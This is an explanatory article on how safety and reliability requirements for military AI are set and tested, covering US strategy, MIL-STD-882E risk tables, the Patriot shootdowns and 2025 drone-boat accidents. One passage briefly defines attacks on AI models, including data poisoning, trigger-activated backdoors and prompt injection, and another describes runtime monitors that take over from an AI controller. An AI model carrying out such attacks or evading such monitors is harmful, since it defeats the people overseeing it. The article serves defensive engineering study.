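# Safety and reliability requirements for military AI

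## What the requirements ask for and where they come from

A safety or reliability requirement for military AI is a written statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to test. Armed forces need such requirements for driverless vehicles and weapons, for software that picks out objects in video, and for the language models that now help staff officers. The fullest public record is American. The US Department of Defense set out its aims in 2018, in the published summary of its first AI strategy. To make its AI safe, secure and robust, it promised to fund research into systems with "a lower risk of accidents", more resilience to "hacking and adversarial spoofing" and "less unexpected behavior", and to "minimize bias".

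Brendan McCord is the person most closely tied to the strategy. A former submariner, he had run machine learning at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology. Craig Smith, host of the podcast *Eye on AI*, introduced him in 2019 as the man who wrote the strategy, while Brookings, the Washington research institute, calls him "an author" of it. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defence, approved the classified version in June 2018, and the Department released the summary on 12 February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019).

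McCord told Smith that for about five decades the Department had treated AI almost entirely as a research matter. By 2018 it had more than 600 AI projects, each with its own way of handling data and fielding the result, and it wanted to put the technology to use quickly and consistently. That move made safety a more pressing concern because, as one official explained in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s First AI Strategy Will Focus on Near-Term Operations — and Safety* (2019), people who turn technology into operations "have to think more seriously about ethics and safety". The Department also faced outside pressure. Thousands of Google employees had petitioned against their company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to sort drone video, and Google had pulled out. Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* treats the strategy's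 publication as an apparent response both to critics who thought the Pentagon was careless about the risks and to those who thought it was slower than its rivals.

### The four aims

The military calls an accident a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to equipment or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to one. Suppose a driverless supply truck is following a convoy, and its software classifies a soldier kneeling at the roadside to change a tyre as a bush. That error is a hazard, and it leads to a mishap if the truck keeps going and hits the soldier. Engineers can lower the risk by making such errors rarer, or by slowing the truck near parked vehicles so that an error does less harm. The characteristic accident with weapons is an "unintended engagement", an attack on something the operator did not mean to attack. The 2018 summary cites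 the Department's existing rule on unintended engagements, Directive 3000.09 of 2012.

Hacking and spoofing involve an enemy. Spoofing means feeding a system false signals or appearances that it accepts as real. For example, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can pull a drone kilometres off course even though every part of the drone works as designed. An adversarial example is an input altered deliberately to make a model get it wrong, such as a military truck painted so that recognition software labels it a bus. A hacker may corrupt the training data (data poisoning), hide behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present (a backdoor, or trojan), or plant text that a language model obeys as if it were an instruction (prompt injection). Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), researchers from the Army, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's AI centre,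 complained in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that most research on defences had looked only at the finished model. They wanted protection at every stage from data collection onwards.

A system can behave unexpectedly without any enemy action. For example, a patrol boat that learned in simulation to keep clear of other vessels may back out of its assigned area when it meets a fishing fleet, because no training run had more than three vessels in it. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The Department also had in mind "emergent effects", its term for effects that arise when two or more systems interact. Shipp and colleagues mention a simulated race in which one trained program won by falling down in unusual ways; its opponent malfunctioned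 and never finished. Testing each program alone would not easily have revealed a fault in either.

Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. If developers train recognition software mostly on footage from one country, it may mistake farm tools for rifles more often in another, so people there are wrongly flagged more often. A program that ranks officers for promotion can also be biased if it learns from past promotion boards' decisions and repeats their preferences.

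### Safety, reliability, robustness and security

The 2018 sentence conflates four properties that engineers distinguish. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its task without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety concerns whether the system causes harm. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a truck that delivers every load on time but runs someone over each year is reliable but unsafe. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs differ from those used in training, whether because of mud on the lens or paint applied by an enemy. Security is protection against people who try to break into the system or use it for their own ends. A robust system can still be insecure, such as a truck that drives well in fog but accepts orders from a stolen radio.

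The properties can conflict. If the truck stops for anything that resembles a person, it becomes safer for soldiers on foot, but it delivers supplies less reliably and an enemy can halt it more easily with a cardboard figure. A buyer who asks for all four properties without saying how much of each leaves the developer to choose the balance between them.

The Department did not define its terms precisely in the published text. The Center for Public Integrity noted at the time that the summary commits the military to using AI only when safe, but does not specify what counts as safe. Specialists have also used loose definitions. Shipp and colleagues offer "performing at or exceeding expectations" as a generally acceptable definition of reliable, but testers could not apply it without knowing whose expectations count.

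### Three kinds of system

When a machine that moves or fires makes an error, the physical effects follow within seconds. On 19 November 2026 Near Earth Autonomy flew a converted Black Hawk helicopter in Tennessee that avoided obstacles, followed the terrain at 300 feet and checked unprepared landing ground for slopes and hazards while remote operators supervised (Soldier Systems, *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution*, 2026). The Army also plans to test three autonomous units: an artillery battery, an armoured reconnaissance company and a company for breaching obstacles. At the start of December Pentagon officials were setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

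Object-recognition software causes harm through the people or systems that act on its labels. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, described as a platform that analyses and fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. The system has since grown well beyond object detection. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a command-and-control and intelligence platform built by Palantir. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data.

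Language models that advise staff produce text, such as a summary of reports, a draft order, or a list of options for a commander. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, set out to give its three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil (Department of War, 2026). Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini there in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026). An error in a plan causes harm only if someone acts on it, so the risk depends heavily on the reader and on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

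The categories overlap. An armed drone usually carries recognition software, and a planning assistant may draw on its output.

### How a model learns, and why its code does not show what it will do

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. If the code makes an aircraft climb whenever it drops below 300 feet, an inspector can find that line and check it. With most current AI, developers instead collect examples, choose which features of them to use, train a model, test it on examples they held back, and then deploy it.

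Take recognition software. The model is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with weights that are close to random. The computer runs a labelled picture through the chain, compares the output with the correct label, and calculates an error, E. It then shifts each weight w slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

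new w = old w − (step size × rate at which E changes with w)

After many millions of repetitions, the model labels most of the training pictures correctly. Engineers call this supervised learning because people supplied the answers. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a simulated or real setting and receives a score instead of a label. Many autonomous machines learn to steer this way. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. For example, a model of a computer network learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, and developers then train them further on examples and ratings of good answers.

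The code that runs the finished model may be short and correct, but it only describes how to multiply the weights. Which objects the model will label as tanks depends on the values of those weights, and no single weight stands for a turret or a track. The Department promised in 2018 to keep funding "explainable AI" for this reason, and researchers can recover part of what goes on inside a model. For assurance, though, a military still has to rely mostly on running the system and measuring the results. A good score on held-back pictures is evidence about similar pictures, but it doesn't show what the model will do in a place, season or battle that the collection did not cover.

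### From a need to a fielded system

A requirement starts as a need. For example, a command might report that it is losing drivers in ambushes on supply routes. Staff officers turn the need into requirements, such as how many tonnes the system must carry, over what roads, and with what limit on collisions. A programme manager, the official responsible for acquiring the system, hires a developer, and engineers check the product against the contract during development. Ordinary military users then try the system in conditions close to combat, in what is called an operational test. A red team, a group authorised to attack the system, may look for its weaknesses. A senior official then decides whether to field it. The formal process of measuring a system against its requirements is called test and evaluation.

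In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2019), his Senate testimony as first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan described the path for AI as problem identification, prototyping, integration, scaling, transition and sustainment. Sustainment matters more for AI than for mechanical parts because developers retrain models, and old test results may no longer apply to the retrained model.

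Four organisations recur along this path:

- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds what a senator at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing called "long-term, high-risk, high-payoff research".
- IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research of that kind for the intelligence agencies.
- The Super Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's chief AI office, puts AI tools into the hands of the forces and supports shared programs such as Maven.
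- The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational tests of major systems and reports the results to the Secretary and to Congress.

The AI office began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Chief Digital and AI Office later absorbed, as Breaking Defense reported. In August 2025 the deputy secretary placed the office under the official in charge of research and engineering, according to Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It officially became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Vincent points out that the new wording changes no existing regulation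 and marks no technical milestone. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, asked the Department to define who is responsible for what in AI. In August 2026 officials were still working on these definitions and expected to finish by April 2027.

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) superseded the 2018 strategy. Under it, the Department aimed to deploy software in hours or days and to manage the risks through "continuous deployment" and learning rather than "flawless forecasting". A strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 now applies and calls for even greater speed. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's guide for programme managers, discusses that memorandum alongside the binding terms of the 2026 defence authorisation act, since managers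 have to satisfy both. The 2018 aims are still relevant as engineering problems, because a truck hitting a soldier is an accident under all three strategies.

### Why an aim is not yet a requirement

Nobody can test a system against the phrase "less unexpected behavior" because it doesn't specify conditions, a measure or a threshold. A tester would need to know the operating conditions, such as the weather, the terrain and the other machines nearby. The tester would also need to know what counts as unexpected, whether to count it per hour, per kilometre or per mission, and what starting point "less" refers to. The other three aims have the same gaps. This is a minor fault in a strategy meant to set a direction for research, but it means that whoever writes the contract has the difficult task of defining requirements that can be tested.

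The table shows one way to fill the gaps for each aim. The figures are invented.

| Aim | Condition | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | Driverless truck on unpaved roads, by day, at up to 40 km/h | Collisions with people | At most 1 in 10 million km |
| Resistance to spoofing | Drone receiving false satellite-navigation signals for ten minutes | Distance from planned route | At most 200 m |
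| Less unexpected behaviour | Patrol boat with 20 or more vessels within one nautical mile | Departures from assigned area | At most 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Less bias | Recognition software on images from two named regions | Gap between the regions' false-alarm rates | At most 1 percentage point |

The requirement in the patrol boat's row is limited because someone had to anticipate crowded water to write it, and the behaviour that causes most trouble is the kind nobody anticipated. One remedy is to forbid an outcome whatever its cause, for instance by requiring that the boat never cross a given line. Runtime assurance can enforce the ban by having a simpler, verified component monitor the AI controller and take over when a safety limit is near. This works for a boat, whose position a simple program can check, but it works poorly for a language model that gives military advice, because no simple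 program can check whether the advice is sound, and experts may disagree about it.

The numbers in the last column pose a different difficulty because testing can measure how often a truck hits people but can't determine what rate is acceptable. Someone has to decide that, based on what the truck is for and how many drivers would die without it.

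## Setting an acceptable accident risk

American programme managers follow a set procedure for deciding how much accident risk to accept. The procedure comes from MIL-STD-882, a system safety standard that covers all kinds of military equipment from design to disposal. The current edition is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), as amended on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists the amended text as current, and a U.S. Air Force test complex still relied on it in safety rules of May 2026. The amendment added harm to civilians to the text, but none of the changes listed in Hales (2023), *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, affects the risk tables.

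### From a hazard to a signature

The procedure has eight steps. The programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, rates the risk of each, lists possible remedies, applies some of them, checks that they work, obtains an official's acceptance of the remaining risk, and repeats the analysis as the system changes in service. It tracks each hazard in a log throughout. For the driverless truck that may mistake a kneeling soldier for a bush, the log would record the misclassification, the collision it could cause, the risk ratings before and after each remedy, and the acceptance of the remaining risk.

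Engineers first rate the severity of the mishap. Any one of the harms in a row is enough to place it there.

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
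| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The scale has no level above a single death, so a truck that kills one soldier gets the same rating as a missile that sinks a ferry.

Probability has five levels, plus a sixth, Eliminated, for hazards that designers have removed. A matrix combines the two ratings into a level of risk.

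| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote: 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable: under 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

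An appendix gives the numerical limits as an example. The binding text defines the levels in words ("will occur several times in the life of an item" for Probable), though figures are preferred where good data exist. The levels cover ranges of unequal size. Remote covers a thousandfold range, so a developer could make a hazard 500 times rarer without improving its rating.

The programme then has to reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the remedies by effectiveness. The best is to remove the hazard through design, for instance by replacing the fuel truck with a pipeline. If that isn't feasible, engineers can alter the design to make a collision less likely or less severe, for instance by capping the truck's speed. The next options are engineered devices, such as an independent sensor that brakes for any obstacle, and then warning devices, such as a siren. Signs, procedures, training and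 protective equipment come last. Programmes should avoid relying on these alone when the mishap could be catastrophic or critical, and they cannot rate a hazard as Eliminated on the basis of training, however extensive.

The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever remaining risk the appropriate official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation", and it sets no numerical limit. More senior officials must accept higher risks. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015) has programme managers accept Medium and Low risks, a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accept Serious ones, and the head of acquisition for the whole service accept High ones. The U.S. Navy (2007) gave High risks to an Assistant Secretary. A representative of the users, equal in rank to the official, must agree in writing to any Serious or High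 risk, but civilians have no comparable representative.

### A recogniser that errs once in 10,000 decisions

Consider an armed drone whose recognition software labels a friendly vehicle as hostile once in every 10,000 decisions. The drone makes 5,000 decisions on a mission. If the errors are independent, the chance of a mission without any is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, so the chance of at least one is

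1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%.

Assume that every such error kills someone. If the programme counts per decision, the probability is 1 in 10,000, which is Remote, and the risk is Serious in the matrix. The probability per mission is 39%, which is Frequent and makes the risk High. The appendix allows either count, because a programme may measure exposure by flight hours, missile firings, miles driven or the life of one item. The programme has to document its choice, and reviewers of the rating should check it first, because it can determine whether a programme executive officer or an Assistant Secretary has to sign.

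In practice an operator or a second sensor would catch some of the errors. If they catch 99 in 100, one decision in a million ends in a death. The chance of a death per mission drops to about 0.5%, which is Occasional, but an Occasional catastrophic mishap is still a High risk. Over 100 missions the chance of at least one death is back at 39%. For a death on a mission to be Improbable, the fatal error rate would have to be below 1 in 5 billion decisions, far lower than trial runs alone could demonstrate. Even then the risk would be Medium, because the catastrophic column has no Low rating.

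The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If a certain camouflage net fools the model, it will probably misclassify every vehicle under such a net. At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer missions but occur repeatedly in each. A single cell in the matrix doesn't distinguish a drone that makes one fatal error from one that makes ten in an afternoon.

### How the standard treats software

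The standard bases how closely software must be examined on the severity of the possible mishap and the degree of control the software has. These are combined into a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most checking. The standard doesn't rely on a failure probability for this because most software is written for one application, so it has no record like the one that lets engineers estimate how often a brake will fail from the history of similar brakes.

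| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no assured chance for anyone or anything to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
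| 4 Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. A programme that doesn't complete the required work must record a High risk at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 or Low at index 4. Its manager then either pays for the work or asks for formal acceptance of that risk.

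If the drone in the example fires based on its own label and nobody has time to stop it, the recogniser belongs in category 1 and gets index 1. If a person must approve each shot, and independent systems also check for friendly vehicles in time to prevent a mistake, the recogniser moves to category 3 and gets index 2.

A language model that proposes supply routes is harder to categorise. It seems to fit the Influential category, but that covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for marginal or negligible harm. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) treats category 3 as the safest available for software that supplies safety-critical information where a mistake could be catastrophic. Under that interpretation, the route planner would need the same checks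 as the supervised recogniser.

### Which checks fail for a learned model

Code analysis most clearly fails for neural networks. For critical software, testers often aim for modified condition/decision coverage, which requires enough test cases to show that each condition in the code, such as a minimum altitude, can change a decision by itself. A neural network's code contains few conditions, and a handful of pictures can exercise all of them without revealing which pictures the model gets wrong. Testers also cannot try every input, because a grey picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has about 10^2466 versions. Nagy and Sivapragasam, both Navy engineers, concluded that a programme probably could not complete the full set of index 1 tasks for a learned function.

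The other checks vary in how well they work for neural networks. Engineers can use design analysis to describe a network's layers, but not to explain why it mistakes a tractor for a launcher. Requirements analysis works for a requirement such as "detect trucks at two kilometres", although the training pictures, not a document, define what a truck looks like. Architecture analysis remains mostly useful because engineers can still confirm that the emergency brake doesn't depend on the recogniser's camera. Testing also works, but it covers only a sample of the possible inputs.

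Safety staff in all three of the older services have acknowledged a gap between existing safety standards and AI. U.S. Air Force airworthiness officials told programme offices in *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) that learned functions typically do not meet some of the expectations for verifying flight software, and that they might need special architectures and tailored criteria. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, describes current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to AI. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the cover letter of a 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F, the next edition of the Department of Defense's system safety standard,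 which called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft's criticality matrix for AI was unfinished. According to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, but the Department had still not decided whether to revise or replace it.

One response is to write new checks. Green describes fourteen tasks that Nagy later devised for AI. They cover development from requirements through algorithm design to testing, and include questions for developers about the model's safety and reliability. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) similarly recommends that developers explain how hazard analysis, data requirements, the learning method, and testing together show that a system behaves as its users intended.

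The other response, which Nagy and Sivapragasam prefer until better analysis exists, is to give the model less control. They apply this to a hypothetical mission in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person in a crowded town, and delivery to anyone else counts as catastrophic. Satellite navigation guides each robot most of the way, and a separate function hands control to a learned image recogniser only when the robot is close to the recipient. This limits where the model is in control, but the model still chooses whom to approach, the most dangerous decision, unless something else confirms the person's identity.

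Civil aviation offers some support for limiting the software's control. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) shows that a learned system can meet the civil software rules at Level D, the second lowest of five levels, where fewer objectives apply. But in the military scheme, even category 3 requires design analysis when lives are at stake. The category also depends on safeguards that are independent and fast enough to work. Adding an operator still leaves the recogniser close to autonomous if that person has two seconds to respond and sees only what the model displays.

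### Accidents without a broken part

Traditional hazard analysis focuses on parts that can fail. Mutuel recommends supplementing it with system theoretic process analysis (STPA), which also covers hazards that arise while every part works. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each process, and then identify unsafe control actions and their possible causes. Failing to give a command can be unsafe, as can giving it in the wrong circumstances, at the wrong time, out of sequence, or for too long or too short a time. When the Army office applied STPA to its planned family of helicopters and the drones they launch, it found missing interfaces. Mutuel nevertheless describes STPA as a possible approach rather than "a complete solution".

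The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved several hazards of this kind. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects, display the result as icons, and send coded signals that friendly aircraft should answer. Programmers wrote the classification rules by hand, so engineers could read them all. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A battery also mistakenly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the radar. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, Patriots appear to have brought down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign. The Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18% of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out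 of eleven shootdowns.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's computers classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado didn't answer the coded signal, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. If they had waited, the computers would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it turned.

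Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, describes the loss of the F/A-18 in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. A commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and the battery fired because it was set to do so automatically.

Only the Tornado's silent equipment was a component failure in the ordinary sense. The classification rules worked as their programmers had written them, and the crews acted as the Army had trained them to. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents. SpaceNews reported that its panel concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy, that the means of identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that the forces could not combine Patriot's data with those from other sensors. The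 panel also noted that some 60 batteries and 41,000 allied sorties gave Patriot millions of opportunities to see a friendly aircraft. As with the recogniser, but on a larger scale, even a very unlikely error could therefore be expected to happen.

In a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never been robustly fixed. The Army later changed hardware, software and tactics.

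### Drone boats and interceptors in 2025

Recent accidents with autonomous craft have been less deadly, and little is public about their causes. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in Navy tests that summer. In a test off California in July, a drone boat stalled because of a software fault. While officials tried to fix it, a second drone boat struck its side and jumped over the deck back into the water. The boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea, where rescuers recovered him. Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris, one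 of those suppliers.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen boats running software from Anduril, another defence company, had rejected their commands and stopped during a Navy exercise off California. The boats were designed to stop when something went wrong, but they endangered other vessels as they drifted. The newspaper also reported that an Anduril anti-drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire during a test in Oregon in August 2025.

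The stopped boats are the most instructive case for a hazard analyst. A boat that stops in a formation becomes an obstacle, as the July collision showed, although engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to a fault, as it is for a truck alone in a field. Tests are supposed to reveal such interactions before a system reaches ordinary users, and Anduril has defended its failures as a normal part of development.

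### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee or quickly understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. People can recover from most faults in a university, which is complex but has plenty of slack, or on an assembly line, which is tightly coupled but easy to understand. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He doubted that extra safeguards would cure the problem, since each one adds more connections.

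Scharre applies this argument to autonomous weapons. A soldier who fires at the wrong target may realise it and stop, but a weapon with a faulty rule keeps making the same mistake until someone intervenes or it runs out of ammunition. Every copy of the software has the same fault. Opposing forces' machines will also interact in ways that neither side can test, because neither will share its software with the other.

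Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, reached a more hopeful view in the 1980s by studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that did dangerous, complicated work with very few accidents. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another, encouraged staff to report mistakes, and in a crisis let whoever knew most take charge regardless of rank. The US Navy's submarine safety programme is a strong military example. The Navy created it after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and has not lost a submarine certified under it since. Scharre accepts that record but doubts that armed forces could match it with autonomous weapons in war, where conditions are new and the enemy tries to surprise them.

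Accident counts don't easily settle whether Perrow or the optimists are right. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and largely sided with Perrow because he found so many near misses. An optimist can reply that no weapon detonated by accident. A long safe record fits both views, since Perrow never claimed to know how soon an accident would come.

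The Patriot case supports Perrow's account of how accidents happen, because several conditions, most of them harmless on their own, combined faster than the crews could make sense of them. But the case doesn't show that the deaths were inevitable, because the Army already knew that identification was unreliable and could have given its crews better communications and more time. The drone-boat accidents fit the same pattern, but they involved prototypes operated by new teams, and nobody has published the hours of operation needed to calculate an accident rate. They therefore can't show what a disciplined organisation could achieve with a mature fleet.

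Discipline was missing when it was needed, both in a war and in a hurried development programme, which is a good reason to keep training and procedures last in the standard's ranking of remedies. Slower engagements, greater distance between boats and safeguards that don't share the main system's sensors loosen the coupling by design, and they keep working when the crew is new or the communications equipment hasn't arrived.

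## How much testing a low failure rate needs

To rate a hazard as Remote or Improbable, a programme needs evidence that the failure is that rare. The most direct evidence is a long run of trials without a failure, and a short calculation gives the required length.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system has probability p of failing on each trial. As in the drone example, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses n so that a system with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

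(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the tester allows one failure, the chance of passing is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

This raises n to about 4.7/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
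|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | about 4.7 million |

Testers describe such a result as 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. This doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how many bad systems developers submit. The tester must also fix the plan in advance. If a tester who planned for no failures extends the run to 4.7/p after seeing one, a system right at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

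Developers also risk having a system that meets the requirement fail the test. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit.

How hard this testing is depends on what counts as a trial. An office with 30,000 labelled pictures can run recognition software on all of them overnight. The driverless truck, with its limit of one collision with a person in 10 million km, would have to cover 30 million km without hitting anyone. A hundred trucks driving ten hours a day at 40 km/h would take about two years to cover that distance. To show that a death on an armed drone's mission is Improbable, testers would need 3 million missions without a death.

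NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could quantify the reliability of software on which lives depend. They found that even reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling number of failures as engineers fix faults, required too much testing. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, was less pessimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warned that standards are therefore likely to leave out reliability figures, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

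### How war breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that testers draw them from the conditions of use, and that the system doesn't change.

Test errors are often correlated, even in peacetime. Suppose a tester has 3,000 video frames from 30 flights, with 100 frames from each. Frames from one flight show the same vehicles in the same light, so the software tends to get them all right or all wrong. If the correlation between errors within a flight is 0.5, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. The 3,000 frames are then equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and a test with no errors rules out only failure rates above about 5%. War strengthens the correlation because a whole armoured column may use the same camouflage nets.

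Testers can sample from the conditions of use only if they know what those conditions are. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, which advisers to the Secretary of Defense drew up in 2019, therefore call for "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" and for testing within it across the system's life. If testers run 2,700 trials in desert and 300 in forest without a failure, they can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 for that mixture. If the next war takes place in forest, only the 300 forest trials count, and testers can only claim a rate below about 1 in 100.

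An adapting enemy causes a worse problem. If enemy soldiers find a paint pattern that fools the recogniser, they will put it on every truck, and an error that occurred once in 10,000 test pictures may then occur in every picture of those trucks. Random samples of past conditions cannot measure the new failure rate, because it depends on what the enemy has learned. Red teams look for such patterns directly, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

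The remaining assumption, that the model stays the same, fails when the model is updated. Retraining can alter every weight, so on a strict reading the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. A recogniser with a monthly update and a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 would need about 1,000 new failure-free trials a day, and the Department's current leaders want new models in the field quickly. Testers can rerun old cases to catch faults that have returned (regression testing). But if developers see the results each month and tune the model to them, its score will rise even if its performance in the field doesn't.

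### Ways to need fewer live trials

Simulation is the most obvious way to reduce physical testing. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges. With these models, officials can run a test far more often than on the physical range, and in weather the range may not have that day.

Simulation's weakness is that extra runs repeat any mistake in the simulator. A simple bound shows how much this matters:

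real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of situations where simulation and reality disagree

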